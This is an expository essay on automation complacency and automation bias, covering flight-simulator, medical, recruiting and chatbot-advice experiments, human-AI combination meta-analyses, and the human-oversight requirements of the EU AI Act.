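An editor can also check a machine more easily than Bainbridge's operator could. Publishers adopt headline programs mainly because they are fast and cheap, not because they judge news better than people, and an editor can compare a headline with its article in under a minute. The difficulty she described returns at large volumes. Nobody can inspect a separate home page for each of 20 million visitors, so an editor can only look at samples and decide whether they seem acceptable.

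Her point about attention depends on how often the machine fails. In the EBU and BBC study, 45 per cent of the assistants' answers had a significant problem, so an editor checking them would find plenty to correct. If the rate fell to one in a thousand, the editor's job would be much more like watching a quiet control panel.

Bainbridge's argument about knowledge applies most directly to editors. They learn to judge sources by using them and later finding out which were right, including which press offices slant the facts and which websites are satire. An editor who only approves machine-written summaries may go months without ringing a source, and a trainee who starts in that job may never learn how. It is reasonable to expect their judgement to suffer, though none of these studies measured it in editors.

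The closest evidence comes from a study of people who used AI to check claims, described in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026). They were more accurate while the AI was helping, but over the following weeks they became less accurate on new claims they judged just after using it. This decline is a reason for newsrooms to have editors verify some stories from scratch. The study is weaker evidence about how much practice editors need, or whether experienced journalists would decline in the same way.

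### Strauch's reassessment and the case for full automation

Strauch concluded in 2017 that the ironies remained unresolved, and he added others, including that automation can hide a weakness that was there from the start. In 1994 a small airliner crashed on its approach to Columbus, Ohio. Its captain had failed two flight examinations before passing each on the second attempt, and he usually let the autopilot fly his instrument approaches. Pilots still had to control the speed themselves on that aircraft, and in cloud and snow he let the speed fall too low. In a newsroom, software that tidies every draft could similarly hide a reporter's failure to check names.

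The same mistake can also recur even when everyone has read about it. Strauch describes three airliner accidents, in 1984, 2009 and 2013, in which pilots relied on an automatic throttle to control their speed and didn't notice that the speed was wrong. He thinks designers add functions faster than companies can train people to use them.

Bainbridge expected people to remain involved in automated systems, partly because automating some tasks costs more than it is worth and partly because the public won't accept high-risk systems with nobody in charge. One objection is that the problems of supervision come from automating only part of the job, since it wouldn't matter that people had forgotten how to do a machine's work if the machine needed no supervisor. Supporters of driverless cars make a version of this argument. Strauch accepts that such cars may improve safety by reducing errors caused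 by tired or distracted drivers, but adds that developers can't yet promise a system free of unexpected faults.

The reply is still right about some systems. Few people who use a pocket calculator, for example, need to be ready to do the arithmetic themselves. A supervisor who catches few failures may not be worth employing, especially if their presence leads the company to test the machine less. Full automation is then the better choice if the uncaught failures are rare or mild enough to accept.

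People still have to design, maintain and correct a fully automated system, and somebody has to notice when it fails. In Michigan the people who noticed were often the accused claimants, and on Facebook's Trending list they were mostly reporters and readers. Those reporters and readers had less information than an editor inside the company would have had, and they could not take a story down.

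## Experiments on people who monitor or take advice from automation

Bainbridge had little data on how well people supervise a machine. Researchers at NASA, the Federal Aviation Administration and several universities began to collect more in the late 1980s, mostly with flight simulators. An experimenter can decide when a simulated machine fails and count the failures that people catch. Nobody did this at Facebook or in Michigan. People missed many failures in plain view. But in a well-known comparison of people with and without an unreliable aid, those with the aid made fewer mistakes overall.

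### Three jobs at once

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people used a desktop flight simulator, where they had to steer with a joystick, manage the fuel and monitor the engine gauges at the same time. A program also monitored the gauges and dealt with most malfunctions. When it missed one, the person had to notice and respond. Each person flew four half-hour sessions.

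For some people, the program's detection rate stayed constant, at either about 88 per cent or about 56 per cent of malfunctions. For the rest, it alternated between those levels every ten minutes. People caught 82 per cent of the malfunctions the program missed when its reliability varied, but only 33 per cent when it was constant. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

The 33 per cent covers both constant programs, including the one that missed nearly half of the malfunctions. Anyone using that program had good reason to check the gauges often. How steadily the program performed seems to have mattered more than how well it performed, perhaps because people remember that a program can fail when they see it get worse every so often.

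In a second experiment, people had only the gauges to watch, and they caught nearly every failure whether or not the program's reliability varied. This result is the main reason for seeing complacency as attention moving to other work rather than as laziness, since lazy people would presumably have missed just as many failures with nothing else to do. Steering needs constant corrections while the gauges usually need nothing, so someone doing both tends to neglect the gauges.

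An earlier experiment had found little sign of complacency. In 1989 Thackray and Touchstone had people watch a simulated air traffic display for two hours, with or without a program that warned of aircraft on conflicting courses. The program failed once early in the session and once late. People with the program were slower to notice the early failure, but over the whole session they detected conflicts about as well as people without it. Both groups had only one task, which fits the idea that complacency arises only when people have other work to do at the same time. With only two failures per person, the experiment was also unlikely to detect a modest effect.

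The 1993 experiment had the opposite weakness, because its program failed far more often than real engine monitors do. In a study published in 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman therefore had the automation fail just once in 30 minutes. People doing all three flight tasks were worse at detecting this failure than at detecting malfunctions when they monitored the engine by hand. More of them caught it when it came in the first ten minutes than when it came in the last ten. People who had only the engine to watch did equally well in both periods. But a third group, with a very simple watching task and nothing else to do, also got worse with time, so monotony can weaken attention even without competing work.

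Even one failure in half an hour is frequent for a good machine. An experiment with one failure a month would take a month to collect one yes-or-no result per participant. The laboratory results are therefore little direct evidence about how an editor would perform with a headline program that makes one serious mistake a year.

### Counting the errors that nobody catches

A drop in vigilance or a loss of skill doesn't by itself show that automation makes people less safe. If *N* faults occur, the machine misses a share *m* of them, and the person catches a share *c* of those misses, then *N* × *m* × (1 − *c*) faults get through. The table combines the catch rates from the 1993 experiment with invented figures for the machine.

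| Faults the machine misses, out of 1,000 | Share of those the person catches | Faults that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 82% | 22 |
| 120 | 33% | 80 |
| 60 | 33% | 40 |
| 20 | 0% | 20 |

When the machine misses 120 faults, the less watchful person lets through nearly four times as many as the more watchful one. But if a better machine misses only 20, fewer faults get through than in any other row, even though the person catches none of them.

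Improving the machine can also let more faults through. If its misses fall from 120 to 60 while the person's catch rate falls from 82 to 33 per cent, the number of faults that get through rises from 22 to 40. At that lower catch rate, the machine could miss at most 32 faults before the total rose above 22. A company that tests only the machine would record the change as an improvement.

The formula treats all faults as equally harmful and equally easy to see. In a newsroom, a better filter might remove the crude hoaxes and leave the ones that also fool experienced editors. The editors' catch rate would then fall even if they worked as carefully as before. The simulator experiments avoid this problem because the malfunctions the program missed were no harder to see than the ones it caught.

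### Engine fires and ice

Experiments on advice test how people respond when a machine gives them false information. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes two cockpit simulations of an engine problem. In one, an electronic checklist that sensed the aircraft's condition gave the wrong advice, and 75 per cent of the pilots using it shut down an engine, compared with 25 per cent of those using a paper checklist. Some of the pilots who made the mistake with the electronic checklist would therefore probably have made it without one.

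In the other simulation, pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400, and a false message warned of an engine fire. Before the flight, the experimenters reminded them of five other indicators they could check, and these didn't support the message. According to the published results, every pilot shut the engine down, though Aviation Today reports "virtually all". Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

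Some of the pilots also remembered other signs of fire that the simulator had never shown. Staff who are asked whether they checked a machine's advice may therefore honestly give a wrong answer. Obeying a fire warning can still be reasonable, since an airliner can usually fly with one engine shut down and ignoring a real fire could be far worse. But it is harder to defend these pilots' actions on that basis, because they described a different policy from the one they had just followed.

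Sarter and Schroeder's 2001 study of in-flight icing compared correct and wrong advice with no advice. Ice can make an aircraft stall by building up on its wings or on its tail, and the two kinds of stall need nearly opposite responses. Some pilots had a display that showed where the ice was, and others had one that showed what to do. Pilots handled the stall better with accurate information than with no aid, but worse with inaccurate information. The researchers concluded that a display of the aircraft's condition may be better than one that gives instructions when automation is imperfect and mistakes are dangerous. A pilot who knows only where the ice is supposed to be still has to work out a response, and may notice that the aircraft isn't behaving as expected.

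### More right answers and new mistakes

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested omission and commission errors in one experiment. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, gives a fuller account of what is evidently the same study. Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target and pressed buttons in response to events, such as a gauge entering its red zone.

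Half of them had a computer aid that announced the events and indicated which button to press. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong but said that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid gave a correct prompt for 88, no prompt for six and a wrong instruction for six. The table shows the average number of correct responses. The unaided group's score for the six events with wrong instructions isn't in the report, so it is calculated here from their total.

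| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct prompt | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it didn't announce, while those without it missed 3 per cent of them. The aided students also obeyed 65 per cent of its wrong instructions. People usually quote these figures. (The NASA report at one point gives 65 per cent as the aided students' accuracy on the silent events, which doesn't match its own count of misses.) Over all 100 events, the aided group did better by five correct responses, so the published abstract's claim that the unaided group did better is true only of the events on which the aid failed.

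In this experiment, automation reduced the total number of errors and changed the kinds of errors people made. The aid raised its users' rate of correct responses by about 13 percentage points on events it handled properly and lowered it by about 52 points on events it got wrong. It would have stopped helping overall if it had failed on about one event in five, assuming people still relied on it just as much. They might have relied on it less, since people have more chances to notice mistakes when an aid makes more of them.

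The 3 per cent figure also makes the students without an aid look slightly more accurate than they were. On the six silent events, the researchers counted any button press, even a wrong one, as noticing the event. On the 88 ordinary events only the correct button counted, and the unaided group scored 82 per cent. The lenient rule applied to both groups, so it can't explain the gap between 41 and 3 per cent.

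The aided students underestimated the aid on average. It announced 94 per cent of events, but their average guess was 81 per cent. The more often students thought it gave wrong instructions, the fewer errors of both kinds they made. (The report's text interprets this correlation the other way round, apparently by mistake.) Doubt may have led them to check, but it is equally possible that students who checked found more of the failures and so gave higher estimates of how often the aid was wrong. Those who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors, especially commission errors.

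A second experiment in the report tested whether a partner would help. It compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs in which both members had to watch for events. On average the crews missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid didn't announce, or 31 per cent. Pairs did not do significantly better than individuals. If each member of a pair had independently missed 31 per cent of these events, both would have missed only about 10 per cent. People may try less hard when someone else shares a job, and the co-pilots also had multiplication problems to do. Telling people about both kinds of error beforehand reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

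### Where the attention goes

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, tries to explain complacency and automation bias together. Someone with several tasks and a fairly reliable machine gradually pays less attention to the information the machine handles. Because the machine is usually right, skipping a check usually does no harm, which makes the person more likely to skip the next one. When the machine eventually fails to give a warning, they miss the problem (an omission error), and when it gives bad advice, they follow it (a commission error). Workload, personality and the machine's past reliability all affect how complacent people become. The review reports that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice doesn't eliminate it.

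Eye-tracking supports part of this account. In a 2005 experiment by Metzger and Parasuraman, air traffic controllers looked at the radar display less often when a program was also searching for conflicts. But in another experiment, moving the engine gauges to the centre of the screen, where people could hardly avoid looking at them, did not get rid of complacency. Manzey and his colleagues later found that people followed wrong advice in three ways. Some didn't open all the readings they needed to check it. Some saw that the readings contradicted the advice but trusted the machine anyway. Others looked at the contradictory readings without taking them in.

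Skitka's experiment fits the attentional account less well. If the students with the aid had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick, their steering should have improved, but it was not significantly better. They also reported as much difficulty and effort as the other group. Their attention may have gone to nothing in particular, or the steering measure may have been too noisy to show a small gain. In an interview with Aviation Today, Skitka put more weight on people's liking for shortcuts.

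In medicine, the same errors occur without competing tasks, as when a radiologist is only reading a mammogram. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists rated a mammogram correctly.

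| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the advice was wrong. The figures compare right advice with wrong advice, so they don't show how well readers would have done without any. If inexperienced readers working alone would have rated 60 per cent of mammograms correctly, right advice added about 20 percentage points and wrong advice took away about 40. If they would have rated only 40 per cent correctly, right advice added about 40 points and wrong advice took away about 20. The readers also knew they were in a study, and a tool that is wrong on 12 of 40 mammograms would be a poor one.

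*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial that likewise compares doctors given advice containing errors with doctors given error-free advice. According to the protocol in *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT-4o supplies the advice. This design can show whether errors in the advice affect doctors' diagnostic reasoning, but not whether doctors would do better without the advice.

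Radiologists may be vulnerable even with a single task because an AI's output is hard for them to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, reports that automation bias increases as it gets harder to confirm an AI's output independently. A mammogram has no equivalent of a gauge that is always right, so a radiologist who doubts the AI's suggestion can only look again at the same ambiguous image.

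Experience doesn't always help, either. Mosier and her colleagues found that more experienced pilots were more likely to make omission errors. Pilots who have flown with reliable equipment for years may have learned how to respond to a fault, but also that the equipment nearly always reports it.

### A folk concept or a measurable habit

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in 2004 that complacency is a folk concept, an everyday label that seems to explain an accident but only redescribes it. For example, an investigator might say that a pilot missed a warning because of complacency, when the only evidence of complacency is that the pilot missed the warning. No evidence could prove such an explanation wrong. The label also shifts blame to the operator from whoever designed a hard-to-monitor display.

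The charge is fair against many accident reports and much of the commentary on Facebook's Trending list, but it is weaker against the 1993 experiment. Parasuraman and his colleagues varied the pattern of reliability and the number of tasks, and detection changed with both, although the experiment could have shown no difference. In a 2008 reply to the critics, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended related concepts, such as trust and mental workload, by arguing that these concepts lead to predictions that experiments can refute.

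*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer-simulated network of simple connected units that reproduces the main findings, including the effects of constant reliability and of more complex tasks. Since a network can't be lazy or overconfident, ordinary learning may be enough to explain why people stop monitoring, though a model that fits known results can still be wrong about the cause.

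Alberdi et al. (2009) objected on more practical grounds that terms like "over-reliance" misdescribe the causes of some errors and so lead to remedies that don't work. They focused on omission errors by people who use alerting systems, and drew on a case study from health care. An invented example shows how such an error can happen without any loss of attention. A doctor examines a faint shadow and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it is cancer. A program marks 90 per cent of cancers and 20 per cent of harmless shadows, and it hasn't marked this one. The chance of cancer is now 0.1 × 0.1 divided by (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8), or about 1.4 per cent, so the doctor takes no further action. If the shadow was one of the cancers that the program misses, the record will show an omission error. Telling the doctor to pay more attention would not have prevented it, because the doctor had looked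 carefully and reasoned well.

Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that even someone who divides their attention in the best possible way will miss some failures, because no one can watch everything all the time. An experimenter so needs to know how often a person should have checked before calling them complacent.

Whether an editor who checks few stories is sensible or complacent depends on how long checks take, how common hoaxes are and how much time a missed hoax takes to deal with. Suppose checking a story takes one minute, and each missed hoax leads to 30 minutes of corrections and apologies. If 1 per cent of stories are hoaxes, checking 100 stories takes 100 minutes and saves 30, so the editor should leave most of them unchecked. Checking every story saves time overall only if more than one in 30 is a hoax. But if each missed hoax led to a libel case that took 200 hours, checking every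 story would save time even if only one in 10,000 were a hoax.

Manzey's group answered part of this objection with a simulated spacecraft life-support system in which a program diagnosed faults. The researchers worked out in advance which readings a person needed to open to confirm each diagnosis, then recorded which ones people opened. Most people opened fewer than they needed, even when the program was right and the omission did no harm. Because this method measures checking directly, instead of inferring a lack of it from a missed failure, it also answers much of Dekker and Hollnagel's charge of circularity.

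It doesn't fully answer Moray and Inagaki, because checking every diagnosis completely may not be the best use of a busy person's time. Their point is harder to apply to the 1993 results. One of the constant programs missed nearly half of all malfunctions, and it is hard to think of sensible priorities that would justify ignoring the gauges in that case. For the program that caught 88 per cent, judging whether people were complacent would require knowing how much a missed malfunction mattered compared with steering off course. Most claims that an editor or a moderator has become complacent require a similar comparison between missed errors and other work.

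### Checking a language model

Recent experiments have tested written advice from chatbots instead of cockpit warnings. In *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave report three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials. They adapted the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose problems each have a tempting wrong answer. In a typical problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to answer some randomly chosen questions correctly and others incorrectly. Shaw told Knowledge at Wharton that people consulted it more than half the time.

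According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), people who consulted a chatbot did 25 percentage points better than people without access to it when the chatbot was right, and 15 points worse when it was wrong. Their confidence rose even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time. Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender".

The chatbot still helped on average. If it was right half the time, its users gained 25 points on half of the questions and lost 15 on the other half, an average gain of 5. The average gain would have been zero with a chatbot that was right on 37.5 per cent of questions. This is partly because the test is designed so that people often fail it alone, which leaves more room for good advice to raise scores than for bad advice to lower them. On questions that people usually answer correctly, a chatbot that was wrong half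 the time would probably do much more harm than good.

An Ars Technica article quoted in the blog post *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* reports that people accepted the chatbot's faulty answers 73.2 per cent of the time and overruled them 19.7 per cent of the time. The first figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many of the people who accepted a wrong answer would have got the question wrong anyway, particularly if the chatbot gave the tempting wrong answer. The fall of 15 points below the unaided group is a better measure of the harm.

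Shaw and Nave agree with Moray and Inagaki that such reliance can be rational. Slashdot, summarising the same article, quotes them as saying that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational" and that a statistically superior system could give better results than people in areas such as risk assessment. People who rely on a system perform better when its quality is higher and worse when it is lower. People who regarded AI as authoritative were more likely to accept its mistakes.

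Other experiments find much less automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares how people at West Point, the US military academy, and members of the public identified aircraft with suggestions from an AI. The rate of following incorrect advice was 9.0 per cent in one group and 3.9 per cent in the other. The experiment could detect only commission errors, because participants never had to notice an event without a prompt. Its rates can't be compared directly with the 73.2 per cent figure, since the tasks and the advice were different.

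The participants' motives may explain some of the variation. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that showed automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where workers are paid for small online tasks, and asked them to judge things they had no stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers earn more by finishing quickly. All four studies without automation bias tested experts on tasks like those in their own jobs, and a few other studies of that kind found only weak evidence of it. The Dratsch study is a strong exception, since radiologists rate mammograms for a living. But radiologists in an experiment know that no patient will be harmed, so even realistic tasks may exaggerate how readily experts defer to automation.

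*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals, in which correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times as probable and wrong advice reduced accuracy well below the level without advice. The tenfold figure probably refers to odds, because a probability can rise tenfold only if it starts at 10 per cent or less. If so, correct advice would raise a 50 per cent chance of being right to 91 per cent. According to the article, explaining an AI's decision doesn't reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes makes people trust wrong advice more.

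A trial in real clinics found no sign that doctors were copying a chatbot. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers trained a classifier to tell apart notes written with and without the chatbot's help, and it did little better than chance. The two groups of doctors also didn't differ significantly in their diagnoses, test orders or treatment plans. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence about how the doctors would have handled a serious mistake, because the researchers didn't plant errors in the chatbot's output as they would in a laboratory. If the chatbot's advice mostly matched what the doctors already thought, their notes would look the same whether or not they had checked it.

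Software development is closer to editing, because the machine produces a complete piece of work and a person decides whether to accept it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent, a language model that writes and changes programs over many steps. They were confident in its work but missed silent defects, faults that produce no error message. They ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal a particular fault. An editor can make the same mistake by checking a machine-written article's grammar, names and links, then publishing an invented quotation without calling the person quoted.

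## Whether restoring a human reviewer works

When a machine's mistake becomes public, the usual proposal is to add a human reviewer. In experiments, people on average decide better with a machine's help than without it, but the two together do worse than the better of them alone. Adding a reviewer to a good program can therefore lower its accuracy. Some ways of keeping reviewers attentive have worked in small laboratory studies. European law will require human oversight of certain AI systems from December 2027, but it sets no minimum for the share of errors an overseer must catch.

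### People and programs together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. They expressed each difference in performance as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores (the standard deviation), with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

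| What the pair's performance was compared with | Average difference (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, when that was the people | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, when that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The better of the two, in choosing among options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
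| The better of the two, in creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

Which comparison matters depends on what an organisation already has. A company that employs reviewers and may give them a program needs the comparison in the first row. A company that runs a program and may add a reviewer needs to know whether the two together would do better than the program alone. They probably won't if the program is better than the people, but if the people are better, the combination tends to do better than either alone.

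In more than 95 per cent of the arrangements studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the machine's output. Vaccaro and her coauthors describe one experiment that used the same set-up for different tasks. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time at both spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds. On the reviews, people scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, four points below the AI alone. On the birds, people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine.

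These averages cover very different experiments, and the baseline is hard to beat. It is the score of the human or the program, whichever turned out to be higher, but an organisation often doesn't know in advance whether its staff or its program is better. When the two are close, choosing the higher score also slightly inflates the baseline, because the difference is partly luck.

A more serious limitation is that average accuracy treats all errors alike, whereas organisations often keep a reviewer to stop the worst ones. Suppose a program gets 50 of 1,000 decisions wrong, and two of those errors would each do 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one. A reviewer corrects those two and ten others, but overturns 20 correct decisions. Accuracy falls because the number of errors rises from 50 to 58, but the total harm, measured in ordinary errors, falls from 248 to 58.

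### The same pattern with generative AI

Most of the systems in the 2024 analysis were older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). They again did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35, 95% CI −0.52 to −0.18), although this estimate uses only 171 results because few experiments had tested the AI alone. The confidence intervals for this estimate and the 2024 estimate of −0.23 overlap too much for the difference to show a decline.

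AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage and had an agent from a different model family check more. They acknowledge that different models may make similar errors and that larger independent checks are needed. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so it probably has little on the newest models.

Dividing the work may help more than having a person approve the machine's finished answer. In the 2026 analysis, pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had assigned the parts in advance, and their average gain (g = 0.22) could easily be due to chance. In a newsroom, a program could group forty reports of an earthquake while an editor rings a seismologist. The editor would contribute something the program can't, instead of giving a second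 opinion on a finished list. But the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways, so the benefit of dividing it remains a hypothesis.

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) responds to the 2024 analysis by calling for experiments that let people learn and that test how they learn. Such learning could matter a good deal for reviewers, who cannot learn when to overrule the machine if they never find out which approvals were mistaken.

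### Whether a better program makes people try less

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, argues that improving a program can make the program and its human reviewer less accurate together. In his model, a recruiter can either accept the program's verdict on a candidate or make an effort and reach the right answer. Suppose a right decision is worth 1 to the recruiter and the effort takes away 0.1. If the program's verdict has an 88 per cent chance of being right, the recruiter does better by making the effort (0.90 against 0.88) and gets every such case right. If a better program raises that chance to 92 per cent, the recruiter does better by accepting the verdict (0.92 against 0.90) and gets 8 per cent of cases wrong. Dell'Acqua assumed that effort always succeeds to keep the mathematics simple, but he expects accuracy to dip without that assumption too.

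To test the idea, he hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and choose candidates by their mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so he knew the right answers. He randomly assigned each recruiter no program, one that was right about 75 per cent of the time, one that was right about 85 per cent, or one that gave the exact answer. They knew how accurate their program was, and they practised with feedback before reviewing the 32 applications that counted.

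All three programs improved recruiters' accuracy on average. Recruiters with the 75 per cent program followed it less often than those with the 85 per cent program and spent longer on each application. They also scored higher, the result that made the study well known and that HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls "clear and striking". But the difference was statistically significant only on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, not on the count of right and wrong decisions. The evidence that the weaker program made recruiters work harder is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made them choose better candidates.

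Dell'Acqua also reports in the paper's abstract that recruiters with the weaker program improved as they learned to work with it. But he found minimal differences in accuracy between the first and second halves of the 32 applications.

The result is a poor reason to buy a worse program. The main comparisons are between groups of recruiters, but an employer would also need to know whether recruiters using the 75 per cent program are more accurate than the 85 per cent program alone. If they aren't, the cheapest accurate option is to let the better program decide. Collins, in the title of *Human-AI collaboration*, asks whether it is better when the human is asleep at the wheel. It would have been better for the recruiters given exact answers, who sometimes overruled the program and were wrong each time.

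Experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones with the two stronger programs but better with the weakest. Like the results for birds and hotel reviews, this suggests that a reviewer's independence helps when the program makes enough errors for the reviewer to find.

### Returning the task and rehearsing failures

A reviewer can also stay alert by occasionally doing the machine's job. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, using three half-hour sessions of the same kind of flight simulation as the 1993 complacency experiment. In one group, everyone took over the engine gauges for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another, only people who had been monitoring the program poorly did so. Both arrangements improved monitoring.

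This supports Bainbridge's advice about regular manual work. The ten minutes of manual work may have reminded people that faults occur, or broken a habit of not looking. It probably didn't help by preserving skill, since people lose little skill at reading gauges in 45 minutes. A newsroom could do the same by having editors choose and check stories without the program for part of a shift. The experiment lasted only an hour and a half, so it doesn't show how often editors would need to do this.

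In one experiment by Manzey's group in Berlin, 24 people ran a simulated process plant with a program that diagnosed faults. Seeing the program fail on rare occasions during training made people check its advice more thoroughly later, but they still didn't always check enough. People who followed wrong advice had tended to check less, but not everyone who checked too little made that mistake.

People who experience one kind of automation failure may not become warier of other kinds. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, describes a companion study in which some trainees experienced faults that the program missed, while others were only told that failures might occur. Those who had experienced the misses later made fewer omission errors because they relied less on the alarm, but they trusted the program's diagnoses as much as before and made as many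 commission errors. Similarly, an editor trained on hoaxes that a filter missed might still accept an invented quotation in a machine-written summary. The study had only 24 participants, so it could have missed a modest wider benefit.

The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This fits the Berlin results if "prevent" means "eliminate". The right kind of training seems to reduce particular errors, so it may be worthwhile even though some errors remain.

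### Holding people accountable

In 2000 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that students showed less automation bias when the experimenters held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. But Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that holding professional pilots of highly automated aircraft accountable had no significant effect on their performance.

*Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports that pilots who said they felt accountable verified the automation more. The feeling may have made them careful, or careful people may be more likely to feel accountable. The experimenters could randomly assign accountability but not the feeling, so only the comparison between assigned groups, which showed no effect, is a fair test of what an employer could impose. Pilots may also have already felt so accountable that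 the experiment could add little.

A later experiment is more encouraging. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was either 60 or 80 per cent reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those held accountable. Accountability may have led them to check the aid, which was often wrong.

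What editors are held accountable for also matters. If a manager counts approved headlines per hour and hears about errors only when readers complain, an editor has good reason to skim. Making that editor answer for every mistake without reducing the workload would mostly assign blame rather than prevent errors.

### Deciding first and seeing the machine's reasons

A reviewer who sees the machine's answer first may adopt it. Suppose a filter passes 1,000 stories, of which 20 are hoaxes. An editor who doesn't know the filter's verdict would catch 60 per cent of the hoaxes, so eight would get through. If knowing that the filter has passed a story cuts the editor's catch rate to 30 per cent, 14 would get through. One remedy is to have reviewers record their own answer before they see the machine's.

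The size of that effect is invented, and the method is slow. The editor has to judge every story, which takes nearly 17 hours at a minute each, and some editors may stick to a wrong first answer when the machine is right. But the recorded answers would show how well the editor does unaided, which an employer can't learn from approvals alone. The HBS AI Institute suggests interfaces that make people engage before they see a recommendation, but Dell'Acqua's experiment didn't test one, so the case for deciding first rests here on argument.

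Another remedy is to show the machine's confidence in its answer or an explanation of it. Neither made a significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis. In the 2026 meta-analysis, people improved more over working alone when the AI's answers came with explanations. This finding is exploratory, but it may reflect a real change, since language models can give explanations in ordinary sentences.

Even if explanations do make people's decisions more accurate, they may not help people catch errors. Suppose a program is right 80 per cent of the time and a person alone is right 60 per cent of the time. If the person cannot tell good advice from bad and follows the program's advice in half of all cases, they will be right 70 per cent of the time. If persuasive explanations lead them to follow it in 90 per cent of cases, their accuracy rises to 78 per cent. But out of every 100 pieces of advice,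 20 are wrong, and the person now accepts 18 of those instead of ten.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate, to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse a decision, and to stop the system safely.

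The article requires developers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to rely too much on the system, which it calls automation bias. The evidence that awareness helps is weak. In Skitka's experiment with crews, telling people about omission and commission errors reduced only commission errors. In Berlin, trainees who were only told about failures were worse at catching faults the system missed than those who had experienced failures.

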